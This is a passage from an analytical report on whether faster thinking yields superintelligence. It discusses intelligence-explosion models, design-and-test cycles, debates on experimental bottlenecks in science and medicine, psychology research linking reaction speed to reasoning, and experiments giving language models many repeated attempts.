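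Fabricating an advanced chip takes about three months. If no generation can take less than that, the doublings in the speed explosion take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes three months. Speed then grows sixteenfold a year but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks something similar is likely in practice, with growth that accelerates until the generation time stops falling, continues at a steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. Software improvements have shorter generations than chip improvements. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2013, noting that an investment that returns 1.001 times its value every hour beats one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because reinvesting the hourly returns would grow it more than 6,000-fold over the year.

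Ord's other argument concerns what grows. *A* may stand for intelligence, but recent models often use it for efficiency, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) belongs to this recent literature, and it concludes that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In the models that Ord examines, the amount of AI labour *L* is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A*. Progress then follows

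d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*), with *L* = *C* *A*.

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *β*, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Substituting for *L* and holding computing power constant gives *A* a total exponent of 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is explosive if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if the extra labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

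Each doubling of *A* in this model doubles the amount of labour without changing its quality, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He writes that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the labour model as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The model does not specify whether the labour comes from more researchers or faster ones, but the difference matters. A thousand researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's ideas, which lowers *λ*, while one researcher working a thousand times faster avoids this duplication.

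Ord also doubts that unlimited labour would bring every ability. Some measures can go to infinity while the system remains quite ordinary, such as the average number of tasks a machine completes before it makes a mistake. A machine that fails once in a hundred tasks scores 100, and one that never fails scores infinity, although its reliability has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent. Hutter's chess example relies on the same arithmetic. Ord applies it to the time horizons published by the AI evaluator METR, which are estimates of how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack creativity, or the ability to keep learning or to learn from few examples.

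Ord raises the same doubt about computing power. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, as in much of mathematics and programming. He suspects that where no such check exists, current systems might stop improving however much computing power they had. This is a conjecture about present training methods, which researchers may replace.

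The theory of AIXI does not remove the difficulty, because it assumes that AIXI receives a reward signal measuring how well it is doing. A current system could write a million philosophical essays overnight, but without some way to tell the good ones from the bad, it would not learn to write better ones the next night. An accelerated woman could judge the essays herself, which would give her an advantage over the system, though at first she would judge them no better than she could have before the speed-up.

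## Designing, testing and revising solutions

An accelerated woman who rereads her essays and rewrites the weak ones is doing a kind of design. In the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, the participant who called choosing a procedure a design task also suggested that design is a fundamental part of what makes a mind better rather than just faster. The participant divided design into defining goals and needs, defining a space of alternatives, searching that space (with big shortcuts, if possible), perhaps optimising the result, and then testing and repeating. The participant wrote that people fail at design over and over but succeed often enough to build civilisations.

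The suggestion would explain why speed seems useless in some cases and enough in others. The fast dog cannot define the problems that people solve, and an expert who has stopped learning cannot revise a solution that fails. A fast human who still learns can do both, and she completes more rounds of design, testing and revision in a day than anyone else.

### Trial and error

The idea that knowledge grows by guessing and checking is older than the debate about superintelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of observations can prove a general theory, though a single one can refute it. Scientists therefore make progress by proposing bold theories and trying hard to refute them. *Objective Knowledge* (1972) describes this as a loop from a problem to a tentative theory, to the elimination of errors, to a new problem. Popper thought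 that an amoeba and Einstein both learn by trial and error, but that only Einstein looks for his own mistakes.

The psychologist Donald Campbell generalized the theory in a 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He argued that any real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping those selected. The variations are "blind" in that nobody knows in advance which will work. People often seem to skip this process, as when a locksmith tries three keys instead of three hundred, but Campbell argued that their shortcuts are themselves products of earlier trial and error.

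If Campbell was right that good judgement is a store of past trials, a fast mind could acquire it by making enough of them. This is about the best theoretical argument for speed, but it depends on whether the trials take place in the world, like those of natural selection, or in the head, where Vinge located the human advantage. Speeding up a mind speeds up only the trials in the head, and these are only as good as the mind's picture of the world. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State tore itself apart in a wind of about 65 km/h, four months after it opened. Its designers had calculated the steady push of the wind, but not how the wind would act on a deck that had begun to twist. Even if they had thought much faster, they could still have concluded that the bridge was safe.

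Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, applied the same scheme to design in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). A designer generates alternatives and tests them against a list of requirements, often in small cycles nested inside larger ones. Simon also showed that the length of a search depends heavily on what failed tests reveal. If a safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings, a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. At one attempt a second, the blind search would take 1.6 trillion years, and the search using clicks a little over eight minutes. Working a million times faster would shorten the blind search only to 1.6 million years.

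### What speed does at each stage

A design project starts with framing the problem. Suppose tenants complain that their lift is slow. A very fast engineer could redesign the motor in a morning, while someone who asked why the wait annoyed the tenants might just hang a mirror in the lobby. Extra time helps with framing only if the designer uses it to question the problem. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay on superintelligence and experiments, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. It also cites the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator of about 100 BC with some thirty bronze gears, which had no equal for 1,400 years. Millions of people had centuries to think of the balloon, so more thinking time of the same kind might not have helped. But few of them can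 have spent even a week on how to fly, and an accelerated inventor could spend a lifetime on it in a few hours.

Speed helps with proposing solutions because a fast mind produces more of them. If each idea has an independent one per cent chance of working, a hundred ideas give a 63 per cent chance that at least one works, and a thousand make success nearly certain. But one person's ideas are rarely independent. If her habits always lead her away from the right idea, she won't find it however many ideas she produces.

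The designer must then choose what to test. Suppose one of 1,024 components in a row has failed and breaks the circuit, and each test takes an hour. Checking them one by one takes about three weeks of nonstop testing on average. Testing whether the signal gets through the first half, then repeatedly halving the section that contains the fault, finds it in ten hours. Thinking faster doesn't shorten each test, but it gives the designer time to think of the halving method. The reading group discussed a similar trade-off in medicine, where an adaptive trial uses early results to decide how to treat later patients. One participant noted that a conventional trial can reach an equally sound answer with more testing, even though the adaptive design looks like a gain in quality. Extra testing is practical for someone who can test quickly, but an accelerated mind in an ordinary hospital has plenty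 of time to think and no extra patients.

When reading a result, the designer tries to learn as much as possible from each test. *Think Twice* cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of data, and suggests that scientific breakthroughs might need less data than people assume. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face. Someone who had never seen a portrait of him could not learn who he was from the 42 pixels, however long they studied them. Extra time to study a result helps most when the designer already has several explanations in mind and needs to work out which ones the result rules out.

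Finally, a designer has to know when to abandon an approach. Speed does not supply this judgement, but it can reduce the time lost to mistakes. At a million times normal speed, ten years of wasted thought take about five minutes of real time. But if every failed attempt also requires a year-long field trial, a fast designer who persists with a bad approach loses a year per attempt, as anyone else would.

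### Twenty cycles or five

A simple example puts numbers on the difference between speed and choice. Suppose each cycle takes six days of thought and four days of testing, and the designer needs twenty cycles. The project then takes 200 days. In general, with *n* cycles, *h* days of thought and *e* days of testing per cycle, and a speed-up factor of *k*, the total is

*T* = *n*(*h*/*k* + *e*).

Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the thought in each cycle to under nine minutes, but the project still takes about 80 days, almost all of it testing. Even infinitely fast thought could not reduce it below 80 days. A designer who thinks at ordinary speed but chooses tests well enough to need only five cycles finishes in 50 days. The table adds a case in which each test takes four minutes, as it might when a programmer runs new code.

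| Designer | Four-day tests | Four-minute tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed, twenty cycles | 200 days | 120 days |
| A thousand times faster, twenty cycles | 80 days | 4.2 hours |
| Ordinary speed, five cycles | 50 days | 30 days |
| A thousand times faster, five cycles | 20 days | 1 hour |

Speed is worth far more than good choices when tests are short, but good choices are worth more when tests are long. This partly explains why people who work with software and people who work with living things expect such different things from fast minds. Anthropic's 2026 post *Claude accelerates protein design* likewise describes checking results as more complex and expensive in experimental fields such as the life sciences.

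The example is unfair to the fast designer in one respect, because it assumes that she thinks for only six subjective days per cycle. She has another eleven subjective years free while each four-day test runs, and could use them to plan for every likely result and pick a more informative next test. If this cut her from twenty cycles to twelve, she would finish in 48 days, ahead of the better chooser. Speed can therefore provide some of the benefit of good judgement, but only if long reflection on the same results keeps improving her choices.

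### The charge of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks that believers in superintelligence forget about testing. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He attacked a scenario in which a new AI works out protein design within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. He also quoted an essay suggesting that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think, as an accelerated human would.

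Kelly replied that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Faster simulations don't remove the problem, he argued, because somebody must check them against the real system, which runs at its own pace. He accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask, but he rejected the belief that it would produce results instantly.

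The history of the Higgs boson supports Kelly on the delay. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the particle in 1964, and experimenters found the particle at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012. Faster theorists could have saved little of those 48 years unless they had also found a way to build the collider sooner. But thought still mattered, because without the theory the experimenters would not have known what to look for.

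Loosemore and Goertzel took up the same objection in 2011, in reply to Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. They agreed that some work cannot be split up, since nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But they argued that the length of an experiment often depends on the experimenter. Someone who seems to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might get the same information from a clever experiment on a tiny scale. Companies, they wrote, complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. Their main argument was that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories that are short of good scientists had also independently reached the physical limit on how fast anyone can run experiments.

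The argument makes it likely that experiments could be faster in many fields, but it doesn't show how much faster. It also fits chip-making better than medicine, where people do complain about the wait. According to figures from OpenAI, clinical development of an innovative drug takes a median of 8.3 years. Average trial times rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, although the US regulator had cut its own review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Some of the trial time goes on paperwork and recruitment, which good management could reduce, and the rest is spent waiting to see what happens to patients.

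*Think Twice*, which answers Kelly directly, lists four ways to get results sooner: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, and raises the possibility of sensors so good that ten cells could replace a million. Simulations could help as well. Once experiments have confirmed part of a model, a fast mind can reuse that part as often as it likes, much as engineers now calculate the strength of a bridge without building a trial version. On this view, designers need to do the slow check that Kelly insists on only once for each part of the model.

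The essay also cites the Second World War as evidence that research can accelerate, with a guess that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. Its examples are weaker than they look, because Britain had a working chain of radar stations before the war began and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before the war. The war effort also added money and people, so it provides little evidence about faster thought.

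Running tests in parallel helps a fast mind more than Kelly allowed, but the number of tests needed rises quickly as each round covers more cycles. In the worked example, each new candidate depends on the last result. If every test has two possible results, the designer can work out in advance what she would try after each, and test those candidates at the same time as the first. Seven tests at once (one, plus two, plus four) cover three cycles in four days, so twenty cycles take seven rounds, or 28 days. The fast designer can do the extra planning in a few hours, while an ordinary designer could not do it in time. Covering all twenty cycles in one round would take more than a million tests. If each test had ten possible results, even three cycles would take 111 tests.

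### Returns to intelligence

In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive gave a more detailed account of the limits that Kelly described. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, a laboratory with plenty of intelligence may be short of something else. He lists five such limits:

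- the speed of the outside world, such as the growth of cells;
- missing data, as in particle physics;
- chaotic systems, which nobody can predict far ahead even with enormous computing power;
- laws, habits and other human constraints;
- the laws of physics.

Faster thinking does not directly relax the first of these limits, but Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to work around several of them over time. For example, a researcher might develop a test on cells in a dish to replace a slower one on live animals.

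Amodei imagines the same AI as in his later essay, one that surpasses Nobel laureates and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. But he expects biology to advance only about ten times faster, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in ten. Both would be a hundredfold acceleration, but the second could be possible without the first if some chains of experiments have a minimum duration. If the shortest route to a certain treatment takes three years of successive tests, greater intelligence can't deliver it in one year, while a ten-year programme can run thousands of such chains side by side.

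He gives three reasons to expect high returns to intelligence in biology. First, the same few people often make several of the major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. Third, successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts. This is good evidence that ideas can be scarcer than experiments. It is weaker evidence that faster thinking would help, because biologists as a group had far more than 25 years of thinking time and still missed the use of CRISPR, which required connecting two things that others had kept apart.

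Amodei also observes that the quality of a design affects how long it takes to test. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and doctors need a large trial to detect so small a benefit. In a typical trial, doubling the size of the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, partly because they worked so well. A better designer may therefore need shorter tests as well as fewer of them, although every test in the worked example takes four days.

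A commenter in an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought Amodei was too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of them eventually, so he does not claim that they are unavoidable. He and the commenter disagree about how soon this will happen.

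By late 2026 most critics thought Amodei's predictions were too optimistic. In a video for investors that November, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review agreed, because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. Dataconomy reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, also of Anthropic, had told reporters in 2025 that AI could not shorten clinical trials.

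A seven-year trial would fit within the forecast's ten years, but at the usual pace the drugs would have to enter human testing by about 2029, with no time for a second attempt if they failed. By OpenAI's figures, only 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter human testing are ever approved. For the forecast to come true, either trials must become much shorter or designs must nearly always work the first time. Alzheimer's prevention trials are especially hard to shorten, because they have to run until some of the untreated participants become ill.

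The head of the drug company Novartis, Vas Narasimhan, has given a more modest estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* quotes him as saying that AI could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better predictions of safety could double the success rate from 8 to 16 per cent. A company that kept the same number of drugs in development would then get three to three and a half times as many approvals a year. The shorter timetable would multiply approvals by 1.5 to 1.7, and better choice of candidates would double them.

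### Could design define superintelligence?

A process can generate, test and revise designs without being intelligent. Natural selection produced eyes and wings this way. A definition based only on finished designs would have to count evolution among the greatest designers in history. Human engineers differ from evolution in how few tests they need. Wings took millions of years to evolve, while the Wright brothers went from their first kite to a powered aeroplane in a little over four years.

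A designer who needs few tests probably combines several abilities. Framing a problem takes knowledge and curiosity, choosing a test takes a sense of probability, and dropping a favourite idea takes honesty with oneself. An engineer who has brilliant ideas but never gives up on the bad ones may be a better or worse designer than one who has few ideas but tests them ruthlessly, depending partly on how much time and money the tests take. Kelly (2017) argued more broadly that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He noted that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. His conclusion goes too far, because if one designer needs fewer tests than another on nearly every kind of problem, people can reasonably call that designer better without agreeing on how to combine the abilities.

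Such a definition might describe a superintelligence as a mind that solves unfamiliar problems in virtually every field with far fewer tests than the best human designers would need, starting from the same information. It would exclude the fast dog and the expert who has stopped learning. The accelerated woman would fail it at first, but she would pass later if her extra years of thought between tests made her choices good enough. Speed would therefore count only to the extent that it improved a mind's choices.

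The definition has practical faults. A plate of 1,536 compounds could count as one test or 1,536. An "unfamiliar" problem may resemble one the designer has met before, in which case a low count reflects memory. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds, few people would care how many failed proofs came before a correct one.

The definition's scope is also a problem. If design means making machines and medicines, the definition omits abilities that most people expect of a superintelligence, such as understanding a joke or comforting a friend. Simon used the word much more broadly, to cover any plan for turning an existing situation into a preferred one, such as the treatment a doctor prescribes or the sales plan a manager draws up. In that sense nearly every intelligent act is design, and the definition adds little to Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest".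 Good avoided the problem by singling out the design of machines, because his argument for an intelligence explosion needed no other kind.

Design is more useful for testing a mind than for defining superintelligence. An evaluator could give the accelerated woman and an ordinary engineer the same broken machine, of a kind neither had seen, and allow each five replacement parts. With a one-hour limit, speed alone would give her a large advantage. With no time limit, she would win only by making better use of the five parts.

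## Speed and reasoning in people and animals

For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people who react faster are also better at solving unfamiliar problems. If fast reactions made people better reasoners, speeding up a mind might improve its reasoning as well as save it time.

### Measuring reasoning and speed

Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. It is the closest thing to adaptability that psychologists routinely measure, although an hour-long test cannot show whether someone would change her approach over months. In the usual test, a person sees a grid of shapes that follows hidden rules, with one shape missing, and picks the shape that completes it.

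Processing speed is how quickly someone does mental tasks that almost anyone would get right with enough time. *A Definition of AGI* lists it separately from reasoning. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) measured it with two reaction-time tests in 2,196 people from the Glasgow area. In the simple test, each person pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared on a screen. In the choice test, one of four digits appeared and the person pressed the matching button. The 30-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds on the simple test and 539 on the choice test.

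Another measure, inspection time, doesn't depend on how fast a person's fingers move. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) describes the classic version, in which two lines of clearly different lengths appear for a split second before another image covers them. The score is the shortest display time at which the person almost always picks the longer line.

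### The size of the correlation

*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants. People with higher intelligence scores were faster on average, and on some measures the link grew stronger with task complexity. Der and Deary report that the review's correlations ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight options. They are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in scores that differences in speed statistically account for.

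| Measure of speed | Source | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.22 | 5% |
| Choice among eight | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.40 | 16% |
| Choice among four, age 30 | Der and Deary | −0.44 | 19% |
| Choice among four, age 69 | Der and Deary | −0.53 | 28% |
| Inspection time | Mashburn and colleagues | About −0.50 | 25% |

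If the correlation is −0.40, the faster of two people picked at random has the higher intelligence score about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the correlation is −0.22, the figure is about 57 per cent. Speed predicts intelligence better than most single measurements of a person would, but it leaves most of the variation in intelligence unexplained.

Some of the link may come from the tests themselves. The intelligence test in the Glasgow study had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds per question, so a quick person could score higher just by reaching more questions.

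*Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022) examined this problem by pooling 142 studies of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test. The standard version allows 40 minutes for 36 problems, but many researchers use shorter limits or none. When people had less than a minute per problem, their scores correlated 0.52 with speed tests that also load memory, such as replacing digits with symbols according to a key. The correlation was 0.31 at the standard pace and 0.17 when people had more time or no limit. These correlations rest on only four, eight and two results respectively, and the change was much smaller for speed tests that involved matching patterns. Still, they suggest that a time limit can make a reasoning test partly a test of speed.

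### The theory that speed comes first

The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought speed might explain intelligence. He built a panel with a home button surrounded by lights, each with its own button. A person held down the home button until a light came on, then moved to that light's button. This let him separate the time taken to decide from the time taken to move. Mashburn and colleagues report that decision time was related to intelligence in young adults, but movement time was not. Jensen suspected that the underlying cause was how fast nerve cells conduct signals.

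Timothy Salthouse, who studies ageing, proposed in 1996 two ways in which slow processing could harm reasoning. One is that a slow thinker runs out of time. The other, which he called simultaneity, is that a slow thinker may lose the result of one step before using it in another. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in her head might work out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and then 47 × 6 = 282. If the second step takes too long, she may have forgotten the 1,410 by the time she needs to add it.

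Only the first of these would help the accelerated woman. A uniform speed-up makes her forget faster as well as multiply faster. She forgets the 1,410 in fewer milliseconds but after the same number of mental steps, so she makes the same mistakes. A person who is naturally quick at arithmetic but forgets at the usual rate has an advantage she lacks. Salthouse could therefore be entirely right about why quick people reason well, and a uniform speed-up might still not improve reasoning on any problem without a deadline.

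Recordings of brain activity suggest that clever people's brains are not uniformly faster either. After a person sees something, electrodes on the scalp pick up a series of waves. The early waves accompany sensing, and the later ones accompany judging what was seen, updating memory and choosing a response. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) timed these waves across three tasks in *Is general intelligence little more than the speed of higher-order processing?* Schubert and Frischkorn (2020) report in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* that more intelligent people showed no advantage in the early waves, but that the timing of the later waves accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in intelligence. That share is far higher than any in the table above and is probably the best single result for the speed theory. But it concerns the speed of particular stages, whereas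 a speed-up in the strict sense quickens every stage equally.

### Is speed the cause?

Critics of the speed theory suspect that simple tasks measure more than speed. A person's reaction time also depends on whether she understood the instructions, cares about the result and is paying attention. Mashburn and colleagues argue that executive attention, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal and resist distraction, is more fundamental than speed. This would explain why the correlation rises with task complexity, since complex tasks require more control of attention.

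The evidence conflicts on whether processing speed or attention better predicts reasoning ability. In 2002 Andrew Conway and others found that a measure designed to isolate executive attention predicted fluid reasoning well, while processing speed did not. In 2019 Gidon Frischkorn and others found that speed was moderately related to intelligence, while their measures of attention were hardly related to it at all. The two teams used different tasks and statistical methods to separate attention from speed, and Schubert and Frischkorn note that psychologists have trouble measuring attentional control reliably.

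Studies that follow children as they grow offer some support for the idea that faster processing improves reasoning. As Schubert and Frischkorn summarise them, the brain's long-distance wiring improves first, followed by processing speed, then working memory, then reasoning. But children's brains change in many ways at once, and better wiring can carry more information as well as carry it faster.

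The most direct way to test whether speed makes people more intelligent is to speed them up. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in a double-blind experiment with nicotine absorbed through the skin. Nicotine shortened reaction times and the delay before one of the later brain waves in a short-term memory search task, but it had no effect on intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues suggest that some structural property of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent, so changing speed alone does little.

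The experiment resembles the thought experiment about the accelerated woman, and its result is what a sceptic about speed would predict. But a drug can make people only slightly faster. Suppose it shortened choice reaction times by 3 per cent, or about 16 milliseconds. Among Der and Deary's 30-year-olds, reaction times had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds and a correlation of −0.44 with intelligence. Even if speed caused the whole correlation, the expected gain would be about one and a half IQ points, which a small study could easily miss. Nicotine also does not speed up every process in the brain, whereas running an emulation on faster hardware would.

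### Slower on hard problems

People who think quickly can still take longer to solve a problem. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed data from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. The participants had taken a matrix test of 24 increasingly difficult questions with no time limit. Those with higher intelligence scores did better on separate tests of simple speed but took longer to reach correct answers on the matrix test.

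Better reasoners may have been slower only because the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so they reached harder questions, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each question separately. People with higher scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight questions but more slowly on the remaining sixteen.

To explain the pattern, the researchers built computer models of the brains of 650 of the participants, fitting each model to scans of how activity in different regions rose and fell together. They connected each model to a simulated circuit in which two groups of neurons compete to settle a decision. When activity across the brain was less synchronised, one group won quickly, often before enough evidence had arrived. When it was more synchronised, the circuit took longer, held information more steadily and made fewer mistakes.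 The balance between excitation and inhibition in long-range connections controlled the synchrony. On this account, a person solving a hard problem must keep several partial results in mind and delay a decision until she can combine them.

The scans support this mechanism only weakly. Average synchrony between brain regions had a correlation of just 0.13 with how long individuals took over correct answers, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation, and it had no significant correlation with general intelligence. Lucky guesses may also have contributed to the behavioural result. The analysis counted only correct answers, and low scorers' correct answers to hard questions may have included more quick guesses than high scorers' did.

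The result is also compatible with fast mental steps. A person who gives up after ten steps of 1.2 seconds each answers in 12 seconds, while one who takes forty steps of one second each needs 40 seconds, even though her steps are quicker. The second person takes longer because she keeps working while the problem is unsolved. If the first person thought a million times faster, she would give up after 12 microseconds, unless having more time also changed her habits.

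### From milliseconds to a thousandfold

Natural differences in human speed are tiny compared with the speed-ups discussed in the debate about superintelligence. In the Glasgow study, a 30-year-old two standard deviations faster than average would have a choice reaction time of 395 milliseconds, or about 1.4 times the average speed. The 69-year-olds took 35 per cent longer than the 30-year-olds, but the two groups also differed in health, schooling and other things that change over four decades.

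The IQ predicted for a thousandfold speed-up depends heavily on how the trend is extended. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If IQ rises in a straight line as reaction time falls in milliseconds, even an instant reaction is only 7.5 standard deviations faster than average, and the predicted IQ is about 149. If IQ instead rises by the same amount with each doubling of speed, a thousandfold speed-up is about 52 standard deviations, and the predicted IQ is over 400. Both assumptions fit the ordinary range of people about equally well. Neither shows how an unchanged mind would perform if it ran faster, because naturally fast people also differ from slow ones in attention, brain wiring and probably much else.

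### Animals with faster eyes

Other species differ more widely in speed, at least in their vision. A flickering light looks steady once it flashes fast enough. The rate at which this happens, called the critical flicker fusion frequency, shows how finely an animal's eyes divide up time. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) compiles this measure for 34 vertebrates, using studies that trained animals to respond to flicker or recorded the retina's electrical response.

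| Species | Flashes per second at which flicker disappears |
|---|---|
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 |
| Pigeon | 100 |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 |
| Chicken | 87 |
| Dog | 80 |
| Goldfish | 67 |
| Human | 60 |
| Cat | 55 |
| Brown rat | 39 |
| European eel | 14 |

Small animals with fast metabolisms that live in bright light had the fastest vision. Healy and colleagues suggest that a large animal gains little from fast vision, because its body cannot turn quickly enough to use the information, and fast vision takes energy. In dim light, an eye must collect light for longer before it can register a change.

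The study did not measure how flexibly the animals behave, but its ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that faster perception brings greater flexibility. Humans rank below 14 of the other 33 species, including the goldfish and the chicken. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at high speed, but dogs already see about a third faster than humans. The human, dog, chicken and macaque figures all come from behavioural tests, so differences in method don't explain this.

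Flicker fusion measures how quickly an animal takes in information, but a species with fast eyes may still think slowly. Deliberation is more relevant, and Hong and Stauffer (2023) studied it in two nonhuman primates in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*. The animals had to pick valuable combinations of items within set limits. When considering the items one at a time was enough to find the best answer, they did that. When it was not, they took longer, and their choices came closer to those of a method that searches through combinations. Like the high scorers on the matrix test, they spent more time where the problem required it, but they also changed their method. To find out whether quick-thinking species are also more adaptable, biologists would need to time decisions like these in many species and test how soon each one changes its approach when the rules change.

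## Experiments on AI systems: more attempts or better ones

Researchers can't make a monkey think a thousand times faster to see whether it becomes more adaptable, but they can give an AI model more computing power. A strict speed-up would only deliver the same answers sooner, so these experiments test ways of using the time saved. A model can use that time to start again from scratch, think longer about one attempt, or try something and learn from the result.

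### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently a second time. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
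|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model running a thousand times faster could make a thousand attempts in the time it used to need for one. The extra attempts would greatly improve its results on problems in the top row but would not help with those in the bottom row. A very small chance of success is hard to distinguish from zero by experiment. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000.

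The formula also assumes that each attempt starts with no memory of the others, like Hanson's emulated workers, who begin every morning from the same saved copy. A thousand slow copies working in parallel could make such attempts as well as one fast model, so independent attempts are a poor use of a fast mind's time. If they help anyway, that is good evidence for the value of speed, but if they fail, a mind that learned from each failure might still succeed.

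Someone must also pick out the successful attempt, which requires a verifier, a way to tell whether a solution is correct. When successes are rare, even a small error rate in the verifier matters. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. It will accept about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so only about one in eleven accepted answers is right. Making more attempts would not improve that proportion.

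### Ten thousand tries

In the best-known experiment on repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in sets of mathematics and programming problems. They used the term "coverage" for the share of problems that a model solved in at least one attempt.

Coverage rose in nearly every case. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems on one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. This is a 300-fold improvement, but if every problem were equally hard, with *p* at 0.02 per cent, the formula would give 86 per cent after 10,000 attempts. The model's few successes must have come mostly from a small group of problems, and it never solved the other 93 per cent.

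The eight Pythia models, an older family trained on less computer code, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. On mathematics, the second smallest model went from solving 0.27 per cent of problems with one attempt to 57 per cent with 10,000. Some of that gain was probably luck, because only the final answer counted and many of the answers are short numbers that a model can guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers that a much better model gave to easier problems, and found sound reasoning behind more than nine in ten.

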